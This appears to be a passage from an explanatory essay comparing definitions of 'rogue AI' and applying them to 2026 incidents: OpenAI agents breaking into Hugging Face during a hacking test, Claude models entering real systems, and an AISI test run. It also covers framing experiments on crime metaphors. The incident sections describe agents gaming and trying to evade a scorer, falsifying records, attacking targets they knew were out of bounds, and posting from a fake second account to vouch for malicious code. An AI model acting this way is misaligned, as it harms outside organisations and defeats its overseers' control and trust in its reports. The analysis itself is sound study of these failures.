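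METR doesn't need to call any of these 44 agents rogue, because its definition applies to a deployment, not a single act. Politicians have used the word more freely. On 30 September 2026, a United States Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". "Securing the Homeland" implies a foreign enemy, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to an American company. METR's president, Chris Painter (2026), described the topic more neutrally in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*.

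In the Frontier Risk Report, METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but no second report covering several companies appears to have come out by late November. METR's reviews that autumn were narrower. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its text. Anthropic supplied much more unpublished data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but that review was about how much AI was speeding up AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested models that were already public. Its results help assess whether models have the means for a rogue deployment, but can't show whether the companies' safeguards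 have kept up.

### The five questions again

The four definitions give quite different answers to the five questions. For ASI10, the table follows the broad version that security companies teach.

| Question | Bengio | Hendrycks and colleagues | OWASP's ASI10 | METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose rule was broken? | Perhaps nobody's; the test is possible catastrophe | Perhaps nobody's; the test is "our interests" | That of the organisation using the agent | That of the AI company running the agents |
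| Was the offender inside or outside the body that made the rule? | Either | Usually inside, as somebody's product, until it escapes control | Inside, though an outsider may be directing it | Inside |
| Whose purpose did the act serve? | The builder's, or a subgoal the system formed | The system's own goal, or a malicious builder's | An attacker's, or a goal the agent has reinterpreted | Any purpose |
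| Who applies the label, and when? | Researchers, before any harm | Researchers, mostly before any harm | A security team, once behaviour has changed | The company or an outside assessor, on finding unapproved agents |
| What remedy follows? | Bans, treaties and social reform | Research on controlling AI | Cut off the agent, save the evidence, find the cause | Monitor, investigate and shut down |

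Under the 2023 definitions, an AI system, like a runaway process, can be rogue without breaking any rule. But a runaway process has no goal, while the researchers worried mainly about systems that pursue a goal very effectively.

### One deleted database

Suppose a furniture shop uses an AI agent to reduce its online storage bill. The owner tells the agent not to touch the customer database, and the next morning the database is gone. The first three rows below give different explanations for the loss. In the last row, the database survives, but the agent has done something else.

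| What the agent did | Bengio | Hendrycks and colleagues | OWASP's ASI10 | METR's rogue deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistook the database for an old copy, deleted it and reported this honestly | No | No | Doubtful | No |
| Deleted the database to lower the bill, then reported that all was well | No | Yes, if the shop's interests count as "ours" | Yes | No |
| Followed an instruction that an attacker had hidden in a file | No | Arguably, though the goal was the attacker's | Yes, on the broad version | No |
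| Left the database alone, but secretly ran copies of itself on another server | No | Depends on what the copies were for | Yes | Yes |

Deleting the database was an unsanctioned action in each of the first three cases because the owner had forbidden it. Bengio's definition excludes these cases because losing a shop's records is not a catastrophe for humanity. The model behind the agent might still be potentially rogue if it could do something far worse elsewhere, whether or not it had deleted the database.

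The agent that lowered the bill is a plain case of proxy gaming. The owner wanted a shop that cost less to run and still worked, and the agent pursued the part it could measure. Under ASI10, PointGuard AI gives a very similar example of an agent that deletes backups because that is the most effective way to save money. METR would not call the shop's agent a rogue deployment, because the owner had started it herself and knew it was running. METR could still add the case to its list of incidents and score it for overreach, because the agent knowingly ignored a limit, and for deception, because its report was false.

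An agent that deletes a database by mistake is harder to classify. A security team might record the incident as ASI10 because the agent went beyond its intended scope, or as ASI02, OWASP's category for the misuse of legitimate tools. Either way, restoring a backup and removing the agent's ability to delete the database would help the owner more than looking for a hidden motive.

If the agent secretly runs copies of itself, it meets METR's definition even though the shop has lost nothing. The owner might find out only from an unexpected bill for the second server, and removing the original agent would not stop the copies.

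## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026: which picture fits

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI had started the agents to test how well its models could attack software. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not realise they had done so until 20 July.

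Most of the known facts come from two reports published on 26 August, one of them by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on six days at OpenAI's offices and the records of about 1,300 agents, including their written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI-safety organisations. OpenAI could remove unpublished information from their report. The records were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

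### What the agents were asked to do

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. The instructions prohibited any other method, and an agent that used one would fail. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure the most its models could do. The company also meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

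Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any OpenAI model, and the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be attacked through the specified weakness. Most of the agents that later attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to work with other agents. Some had budgets large enough to run for days.

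On 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in an internal service that other agents could read. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," wrote one of the agents that found it. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had started. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks they discussed were ones that no model had ever solved.

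In less than four hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, according to Greenblatt's summary (2026). They did not simply submit it, because they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that a scorer would examine their records and disqualify any agent that had obtained the flag in a forbidden way. OpenAI was not running that check, so an agent could have submitted the calculated flag and passed. Instead, the agents spent days trying to get round the check.

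The agents were interested in Hugging Face because it might hold information about the scorer. About 700 of them joined the attack. They gained administrator access to parts of the company's systems and downloaded four private code repositories, along with other private data. Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

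### Did they want the answers?

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI's technical report also says that they "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Wijk and colleagues disagree and think that most of the agents cared more about how the scorer worked.

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or the records of earlier attempts. When the model had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. These figures are rough, because the investigators had no time to check them carefully and they found the two motives hard to separate. For example, an agent might want to read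 someone else's attempt to find the solution or to see how the scorer had treated it.

The order of events supports Wijk and colleagues. The agents on the board could already calculate their flags, and many had decided that their tasks had no legitimate solution, but they still needed a way to make a forbidden method look like the permitted one. OpenAI's description fits some of the other activity better, since agents had asked on the board for test material held at Hugging Face and later downloaded a private archive from a very similar test. Both motives were probably present, but an agent that studies the scorer is preparing to hide its cheating, so it resembles a rogue trader more than an agent that only copies answers does.

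### Were they rogue traders?

OpenAI was in much the same position as a bank that employs a rogue trader. It had built the agents, given them work and set limits, and the agents' reasoning shows that they could identify those limits. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra," one wrote. Another noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators describe one agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. They found between three and six that considered reporting the misconduct to a human or anyone else outside the board, but none that did.

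The agents were also pursuing what OpenAI had rewarded. During training, a model receives a reward when its work passes an automatic check, which makes it more likely to act the same way again. OpenAI discovered after the break-in that it had sometimes rewarded cheating. For example, it had asked one agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent got into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received the reward. Over part of one training run, agents probed systems outside their tasks more and more often. Kimberly Krawiec made a similar point about banks that pay bonuses on profits from forbidden bets, although OpenAI does not seem to have known that it was rewarding cheating.

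Like Nick Leeson, some of the agents tried to falsify their records. At least a fifth of those the investigators studied showed an interest in doing so, and about 7% managed it in small trials. But Leeson had to deceive his superiors in London, while the agents almost always had the automatic scorer in mind. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people.

OpenAI's supervision was poor even by the standards of Barings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that the company had several chances to act before the attack. The dates in OpenAI's report bear this out:

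| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have | Agents were still using message boards in June |
| 27 June | Staff traced an alert to agents in an ExploitGym test, which were using a message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
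| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that somebody had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in by an unknown attacker | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert revealed unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the tests, and on 20 July it connected its agents with the break-in |

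OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the message board's importance in early July. That sounds like negligence, which is also the most likely explanation for Barings. The 27 June decision is a little worse, because staff knew agents were misusing a service and let them continue.

The trader picture fails in two ways. If Jérôme Kerviel had closed his bets at the right moment, Société Générale would have kept a real profit. A false ExploitGym score was worthless to OpenAI, which was trying to find out what its models could do. OpenAI had rewarded cheating in training but had no reason to welcome it on this test.

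Leeson and Kerviel also worked for their own success, whereas some agents gave up theirs. Agents on the board recruited others that had little of their budget left for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but might teach the rest something about the scorer. When one volunteer tried to delay, another agent urged it to "please honor commit" because the result could save hundreds. The volunteer wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, then decided in favour of the sacrifice. (The investigators did not confirm that it went ahead.)

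### A secret civilisation?

The state picture looks more promising for the group than for single agents. One agent with a large budget took over the notes of the agent that had founded the board. While it was active, it sent out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Others set up personal mailboxes and rules for vetoing a risky step. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

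Sometimes these rules worked. An agent that wanted to e-mail the owner of a private dataset asked the board for permission. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the first agent dropped it. The agent that objected used the same name as the one that had supplied the first Hugging Face credentials for the attack.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described networks of agents like this one as secret AI civilisations. The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected to the description and said the agents did as they were told. Summify's *The Truth about OpenAI's "Secret AI Civilizations"*, a summary of an episode about the phrase, also rejects it, calling the agents' behaviour a predictable result of running language models without supervision and their written reasoning probably a performance. The essayist Venkatesh Rao finds the evidence stranger than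 either "AI civilization" or "bad sandbox" suggests (a sandbox is an isolated test environment). He points out that words can help produce behaviour even when they explain it wrongly. An agent that wrote "We should obey collective" may have cooperated partly because it had written that, without belonging to anything like a society.

Patel's phrase captures the scale and speed of the cooperation, but it suggests a people with aims of its own. The agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set. A rogue government usually denies that its accusers have any right to judge it, whereas these agents put most of their effort into satisfying a judge. In that respect Seth's objection seems right, even though the agents ignored OpenAI's instructions on how to pass the test.

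The agents weren't independent either. They ran on OpenAI's computers with budgets that OpenAI had set, and on 25 July the company stopped all use of the research model, an option the United States did not have with North Korea. OpenAI had started all the agents but did not know about their joint project, so it is debatable whether they formed a rogue deployment in METR's sense.

The state picture does have some support, because some agents treated the board as an authority in its own right. An agent that had obtained credentials for another company's service noted that the board had not prohibited using them and concluded that it was free to find out what they gave access to. Agents that OpenAI started after 13 July also found the board and began signing their messages, so the rules outlasted the agents that had made them. But the board was a weak authority. In one case an agent proposed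 a risky step, gave the others about forty seconds to object, and then went ahead.

### Newport's runaway loop

The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Has AI Gone Rogue?* that the agents had no agenda, and he explains the break-in by how such systems work. A program called a harness sends a language model a description of the task and a prompt for the next step. The model generates a step, and the harness carries it out with its tools, then sends the model the result and prompts it again. This loop may run for days without a person looking at it.

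Newport thinks the weak point is the language model. It has learned to produce text that could plausibly have appeared in its training material, and plausible text needn't follow any norm. This is why chatbots invent quotations. Companies train their models further to correct such faults, but Newport thinks this method is too crude to teach a complicated set of human values. A junior engineer asked to attack a test server would understand the purpose of the exercise and would never steal the answers instead, but a language model may treat stealing them as just another plausible plan.

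Newport compares the agents to a dog with a weedwhacker strapped to its back. If the dog jumps the fence and damages the neighbours' cars, its owner can't complain that it went rogue, because everybody knows dogs are unpredictable. He calls OpenAI's conduct "spectacularly negligent". He adds that other powerful systems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, have never gone rogue, but this comparison is weak because AlphaFold has no tools for breaking into anything.

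His account does explain several things. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the break-in, and much of what the agents did was pointless, beginning with their attempts to fool a check that OpenAI was not running. Some treated it as possible that Hugging Face's computers might control their test programs, though the investigators found no good reason to think so. OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to break into outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran the same kind of test with the instructions and software that customers normally get.

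But Newport describes a single system that was trying to steal answers, and his essay does not deal with the message board. The evidence from the board contradicts him on two points. First, the agents wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds and then attacked it anyway. They recognised the norm, so a failure to understand the exercise can't be the whole explanation. He could reply that what they wrote was only plausible text, but that would not explain why an ethical objection stopped the e-mail to the dataset's owner.

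Second, the agents pursued the same aim for days, dividing up the work and dropping projects that failed, whereas Knight Capital's Power Peg only repeated the same kind of order. OpenAI's findings suggest that training was a reason for this. Newport considers the later training too crude to teach good norms, but it was effective at teaching bad ones because it sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for going outside their tasks.

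OpenAI's attempted fix in early July shows why the difference matters. Restarting a machine usually cures a runaway process. OpenAI rebuilt its internal service on 6 July, which wiped out the old message board, but agents had created a new one by 8 July. The company had repaired the service, then resumed running persistent models on tasks that some of them could not complete.

Newport's conclusion about blame still holds despite these objections. An owner who knows that her dog can plan an escape has even more reason to watch it, and OpenAI had seen agents get out of bounds in May and June. Newport's claim that nobody bothered to check on the system is slightly unfair, since staff investigated twice before the attack. One of the independent investigators, writing personally in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". Newport objects to frightening people instead of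 holding companies to account, but the incident can be both a warning about what such agents can do and a case of negligence.

### Whose purpose did the attack serve?

Hugging Face had good reason to begin with the malicious-program picture, since somebody else's software was running on its computers without permission. The company said an autonomous AI agent was responsible but did not know whose, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

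Neither of the August reports identifies any outsider who directed the agents or gained from what they did. The nearest thing to an outside influence was the board, where a message could lead a newly arrived agent away from its task, much as a memo misled Snyk's imaginary Indexer. But those messages came from other OpenAI agents trying to pass the same test, not from an attacker. Of the 100 agents that Wijk and colleagues classified, 25 gave an assignment from another agent as one of their reasons for joining the attack.

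The picture therefore describes the break-in well from Hugging Face's side but is wrong about its purpose. Part of the usual remedy still worked, since Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials and shut the agents out without needing to know why they had broken in. Finding a culprit is much harder, because nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the agents to enter Hugging Face, whereas Robert Morris had at least intended his worm to enter other people's computers. Whether OpenAI should pay for the harm is a separate question that does not depend on malice.

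People described the break-in according to what they wanted to explain. On 28 July an executive at Modal, a cloud-computing company, told Reuters that "the rogue agent" had used a system that one of Modal's customers had left open to anyone. He was explaining that Modal's own platform had not been breached. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the remark on his blog and filed it under "accidental cyberattacks". "The rogue agent" implies a single offender, when hundreds of agents had cooperated. "Accidental" is true of OpenAI, but it leaves out that the agents had identified Hugging Face as out of bounds. OpenAI wrote in its own summary that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which is more accurate than either but doesn't mention that its training had rewarded similar behaviour.

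### How far each picture goes

| Picture | What it explains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Trader | The agents exceeded limits they could identify, pursued a score, tried to falsify records, and worked for a firm that missed the warnings | Agents that gave up their own chance of passing; a false score that was worthless to OpenAI |
| State | Hundreds of agents cooperated under rules of their own | They had no independent power, and they wanted OpenAI's scorer to pass them |
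| Runaway process | Nobody wanted the attack, much of the effort was pointless, and no person stopped it | The agents planned, changed their methods and recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds |
| Malicious program | Hugging Face suffered an intrusion by software that had no right to be there | No outsider's purpose lay behind it |

The trader picture explains the most, particularly about OpenAI's responsibility, but it would be a mistake to look for a single Leeson among the 700 agents. The agent that coordinated much of the work on the board was not one of the main organisers of the attack on Hugging Face. Removing that agent would have left hundreds of others with the same training and the same impossible tasks.

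OpenAI's planned remedies match this mixture. It promises tighter isolation, closer monitoring and quicker ways to shut tests down, all measures familiar to banks and brokerages. It also plans to stop rewarding models for cheating during training, the nearest equivalent to reforming traders' bonuses. The company claims that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues did not assess that claim because their agreement with OpenAI excluded its safeguards and planned remedies.

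## Two sets of 2026 tests: was an instruction broken?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face using a method that their instructions had ruled out. Two more disclosures came within a fortnight of OpenAI's, and in both it is much harder to find an instruction that an agent disobeyed. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had got into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, said it had found similar behaviour in one of its own tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

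The Claude models used an internet connection that people had left open by mistake, and AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose, so neither group of agents had escaped. Journalists still described both cases in the language of escape and revolt. In Fortune, Nolan (2026) wrote that the Claude models "broke out" of a test environment, and The Decoder headlined its article on AISI's case *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*.

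### What Anthropic told its models

The tests were capture-the-flag challenges, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). As in ExploitGym, the model had to retrieve a flag, here by breaking into another machine in a fictional scenario. In its instructions, Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where it could look for the flag.

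Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environments, had misunderstood each other, and the machines could reach the internet. Neither company noticed until late July, when Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after reading about the Hugging Face break-in. It found six runs in which Claude had entered real systems, the earliest in April.

The statement about internet access was a description, and a false one, but it did not prohibit anything. If a manager tells an employee that the stationery cupboard is empty, and she finds pens in it, she doesn't disobey him by taking one. She may still have good reason to ask whose pens they are. The three models differed in how they dealt with that question:

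| Model | What it did | Sign that the target was real | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Entered a company whose website shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data | It recognised in all four runs that the system was real | Carried on in all four |
| Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a booby-trapped software package, which ran on 15 real systems | It wrote early on that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay" | Argued its way back to the view that everything was simulated |
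| Internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It noticed that the machine had no connection with the exercise | Stopped |

Designers of such tests deliberately add realistic details, so a realistic-looking target is weak evidence that the target is real. The models had a fair reason to treat the first systems they found as part of the exercise, but that excuse became weaker as the runs went on. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an e-mail account, and tried several ways of getting money to buy the number. Anthropic admits that a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just a test. Mythos 5 also cited the date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged, although the date was correct.

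Anthropic concluded that no model had pursued a goal of its own. It says the models that carried on after recognising a real system did so because they assumed the system was part of the challenge. But Anthropic gives this explanation for only two of the four Opus 4.7 runs and doesn't say why the other two continued.

In July, Anthropic also called the models' false belief arguably reasonable. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's later analysis found Mythos 5's reasoning biased towards concluding that its targets were simulated. An agent that reaches a false belief by favouring the convenient answer has a weaker excuse than one that makes an honest mistake.

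### An invented reviewer

AISI ran its test 122 times between 25 and 28 July, with seven models. Each agent had to break into a simulated network and find a flag. Like OpenAI, AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 could not find a way into the network and began searching GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It found a project that matched a keyword from the exercise and mistook it for part of the test. It then proposed a change containing malicious code and used a second account, posing as another person, to recommend the change to the project's maintainer (the person who decides what goes into the software).

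Another user warned publicly that the change contained malware. In the part of AISI's technical report that Willison reproduces, the agent denied this and posted a comment from its second account saying that it had checked the code and found nothing wrong. According to a summary of its reasoning, the agent planned to delay this comment so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". It then thanked the second account for its "independent verification". The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

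The agent's deception of the maintainer isn't conclusive evidence that it knew it was doing wrong. An agent that thought he was a character in the exercise would also have had to deceive him to win. AISI says it can't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

### Ten runs in 122

Ten of the 122 runs, about 8%, were affected, but the share varied greatly between models. Both GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from one run, so the other nine affected runs must have been Mythos 5's.

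| Model | Runs | Unsanctioned actions | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 19 | 10 (8%) |

These percentages don't measure how often the models would behave this way in ordinary use. AISI had asked the agents to attack something, removed their usual filters and given them access to the open internet. It says nobody can buy the models in that configuration. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task look impossible to complete within its scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks encourage agents to overstep, though some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions.

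The runs also influenced one another. One agent left instructions on GitHub for reusing its accounts, and later agents found them. *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, Chaos Labs' summary of the technical report, states that GPT-5.6 Sol used an account that an earlier agent had left behind. Ten affected runs are therefore weaker evidence than ten independent failures would be.

The figure depends heavily on the test. Järviniemi and colleagues, who work at AISI, later tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, each of which began with notes on failed attempts to solve a task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Anthropic's rate was much lower, at six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That doesn't show that Anthropic's tests were safer, because Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, while AISI also counted attempts,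 and Anthropic says that most of its test environments have no internet connection.

### Did they do what people told them?

Anil Seth, who also rejected the talk of secret AI civilisations, told the BBC that in the Anthropic case the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". He thinks that phrases such as "going rogue" make controlling AI even harder. Kamal Ahmed's *'Going rogue'* (2026), a column in Fortune, quotes him with approval.

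Seth is right that the Claude models were following an order to break into a computer, and that nobody had told them to leave any particular computer alone. But "exactly" is too strong, because Anthropic wanted an attack on an invented company. If a removal firm empties number 21 because the customer's note about number 12 was smudged, it hasn't defied the customer, but it hasn't done exactly what he asked either. Opus 4.7 is the hardest case for Seth, since it continued its attack after working out that the computer belonged to somebody else.

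Seth's remark fits AISI's test less well. AISI wrote that it had never before seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world "without specific prompting". The prompt, which Järviniemi and colleagues reprint, did encourage persistence with the line "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work". But nothing in it suggested inventing a second reviewer, so the agent was not simply following orders when it invented one.

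That doesn't make the agent disobedient. "Without specific prompting" means nobody asked for the deception, and AISI says in the same report that it had not told the agents to avoid social engineering. A sales representative can likewise write a fake customer review that her employer neither requested nor thought to forbid.

### Who benefits from the word?

Ahmed's own objection is that "going rogue" is convenient for AI companies, because people who think agents act autonomously will hold the companies less responsible. He borrows the phrase "accountability laundering" from Kate Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California. Speaking in Barcelona earlier in 2026, Crawford described a shell game in which the designer of a system, the business that deploys it, the client and the user can each say that it isn't yet clear who is responsible.

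Anthropic doesn't call its models rogue in its July account. It says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a promise about repairs, not an acceptance of legal liability, but it hardly blames the software. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to avoid the word. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, and admitting to a badly configured test does less harm to a company that sells AI models than admitting that a model attacks strangers. Ahmed is probably right that "rogue" draws attention away from a company's procedures, but he overlooks that the word also damages the product's reputation.

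AISI, a public body, had the most to explain about its own tests. It had chosen the permissive conditions and had no system for watching the agents as they worked. AISI says so in its report, where it calls the conduct "unsanctioned". The Decoder's headline about an agent that "went rogue" leaves out those choices, so Ahmed's objection applies to the headline even though no company gained from it directly.

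Anthropic replied that AISI's test settings did not represent any of its production models, according to *Umělá inteligence útočí. Agenti AI si vytvářeli falešné identity*, a Czech iDNES.cz report based on Reuters. That is true, and AISI had said much the same. But AISI had removed only the filters, not the training meant to stop a model from harming people, and Anthropic was responsible for that training. AISI and Anthropic can share responsibility without either laundering it. Crawford's phrase would fit if AISI had blamed only the model and Anthropic had blamed only the test. But in August, AISI admitted that its design had partly enabled the behaviour, and Anthropic said it was investigating why its model had acted as it did.

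### Limits that nobody wrote down

An agent can exceed its authority only if that authority has limits. Barings had told Nick Leeson what he could trade, and some of OpenAI's agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside the area they were allowed to attack. AISI's prompt set less complete limits. Chaos Labs writes that AISI meant people and outside computers to be off limits, but the prompt only listed which networks were in and out of scope and gave no rules for using the public internet.

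AISI published the full prompt, and Bruce Schneier concluded from it that the models had broken no rules. In Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), which still uses "rogue" in its title, he writes that they found loopholes, as a genie would. On this reading, anything the prompt did not forbid was allowed. AISI, by contrast, called the actions unsanctioned.

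People who hire others usually assume, as AISI did, that they don't need to spell out limits the job plainly implies. A customer who hires a locksmith to open number 12 doesn't need to tell her to leave the neighbours' doors alone. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. But breaking an implied limit counts against an agent only if the agent could have worked out that the limit existed.

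Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. To test Mythos 5, Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the model proposed its malicious change and replaced wording that misleadingly described real people as "personas". They added up to 16 corrections, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either questioned the model or let it continue in a simulation without internet access.

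With about four corrections, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. When it continued with the task, it kept attacking in every trial, even with all 16 corrections, one of which was an explicit statement that the maintainer was not an authorised target. When the researchers also added an instruction not to attack, it continued the attack in only 3 of 25 trials.

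So the model could recognise the limit, at least when asked, and a loophole doesn't fully explain its behaviour. But answering a question is different from raising it during a task, and the original agent had worse information than the one in the experiment. The researchers suspect that training had rewarded reasoning that lets a model finish its task, but they had no access to the training data to check. Some of Mythos 5's answers even used the unwritten limit to justify crossing it, on the grounds that no responsible exercise would require an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be one.

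The experiment also suggests that a direct prohibition is worth writing even when the limit seems obvious. Anthropic similarly said that Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. Since the prohibition still failed in 3 of 25 trials, AISI is right to plan technical controls as well.

When a limit is only implied, saying that an agent "exceeded its authority" is a judgement about what it should have inferred, and whoever left the limit unwritten shares the fault. That judgement concerns only the agent and the people who set its task. But GitHub's terms of service applied regardless of what AISI had told the agents to do, and GitHub confirmed that some of their actions had violated those terms.

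## Whether wording changes judgement: the experiments

Anil Seth fears that headlines saying AI agents "went rogue" make AI harder to control, and other critics say the phrase protects companies. These are claims about how readers respond to a word, so experiments can test them.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether the word "rogue" itself changes people's judgements. The closest evidence comes from experiments on metaphors for crime and on descriptions that make AI systems sound more or less like people.

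### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students in California a short report about rising crime in an invented city, Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting the city, with the same crime figures in both versions. The researchers then asked what Addison should do and sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police, and social reform, such as better schools. 74% of the students who read about a beast proposed enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus.

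The students' answers fit the metaphors. The researchers also asked 28 other people about real beasts and viruses. For a beast, these people wanted to hunt it down and kill or cage it. For a virus, they wanted to find the source and stop the spread. Yet only 3% of the students named the metaphor as the part of the report that had influenced them most, while most pointed to the statistics.

The researchers ran four more experiments online to test how this worked. A single word was enough to produce a similar difference when it was used to describe crime. When people only thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report that contained neither word, the two groups' answers did not differ. In another experiment, people chose which aspect of Addison to investigate, and 40% of the beast group but only 22% of the virus group chose the police or the prisons. The effect disappeared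 when the researchers moved the word from the first sentence to the last. They concluded that an early metaphor guides how people interpret what comes next. If "rogue" works the same way, it should matter more in a headline than in a closing paragraph.

### A failed replication and a reply

*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) reported a second series of studies, which found the effect again when people chose from a list of policies. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) used the same list in four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States. These experiments added a version that began "Crime is a problem" and removed phrases such as "defense systems have weakened" from some versions, because such phrases could have continued either metaphor.

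The metaphor had no detectable effect in any of the four experiments. The first three, with about 250 people each, were too small to rule out a slight effect, but the fourth had 1,026. Each person in the fourth was scored from 0 to 2 by how many of their two favourite policies were enforcement rather than reform. The average score was 1.05 for people who read "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". In the two experiments where people also gave their preferences before reading the report, reading about crime moved them towards enforcement, whichever word the report used.

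Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, traced the disagreement to one policy, which combined neighbourhood watch programmes with community outreach. Both teams had counted it as enforcement. In a new survey, people placed it at 37 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), whereas an earlier and much smaller group had placed it at 59. Thibodeau and Boroditsky recoded it as reform and combined Steen's fourth experiment with a new one of their own. With the new coding, people who had read the beast metaphor favoured enforcement slightly more often than the others did, whereas with the old coding they had favoured it less often.

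The result is weak evidence about enforcement because it changes direction when researchers reclassify one answer, neighbourhood watch. The raw choices are harder to dismiss because they don't depend on that classification. In the virus group, 32% put neighbourhood watch first, compared with 20% in the beast group.

To avoid the ambiguity, Thibodeau and Boroditsky also ran an experiment with only two options, police patrols and school reform. They reported a significant effect because more than half of the answers (54.4%) matched the metaphor. Comparing the two groups directly is less convincing, because with roughly 260 people in each, a gap as large as theirs would appear about 8 times in 100 even if the words made no difference.

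| Experiment | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|
| 2011: own suggestions, metaphor repeated | 74% | 56% |
| 2011: own suggestions, a single word | 71% | 54% |
| 2011: which aspect to investigate | 40% | 22% |
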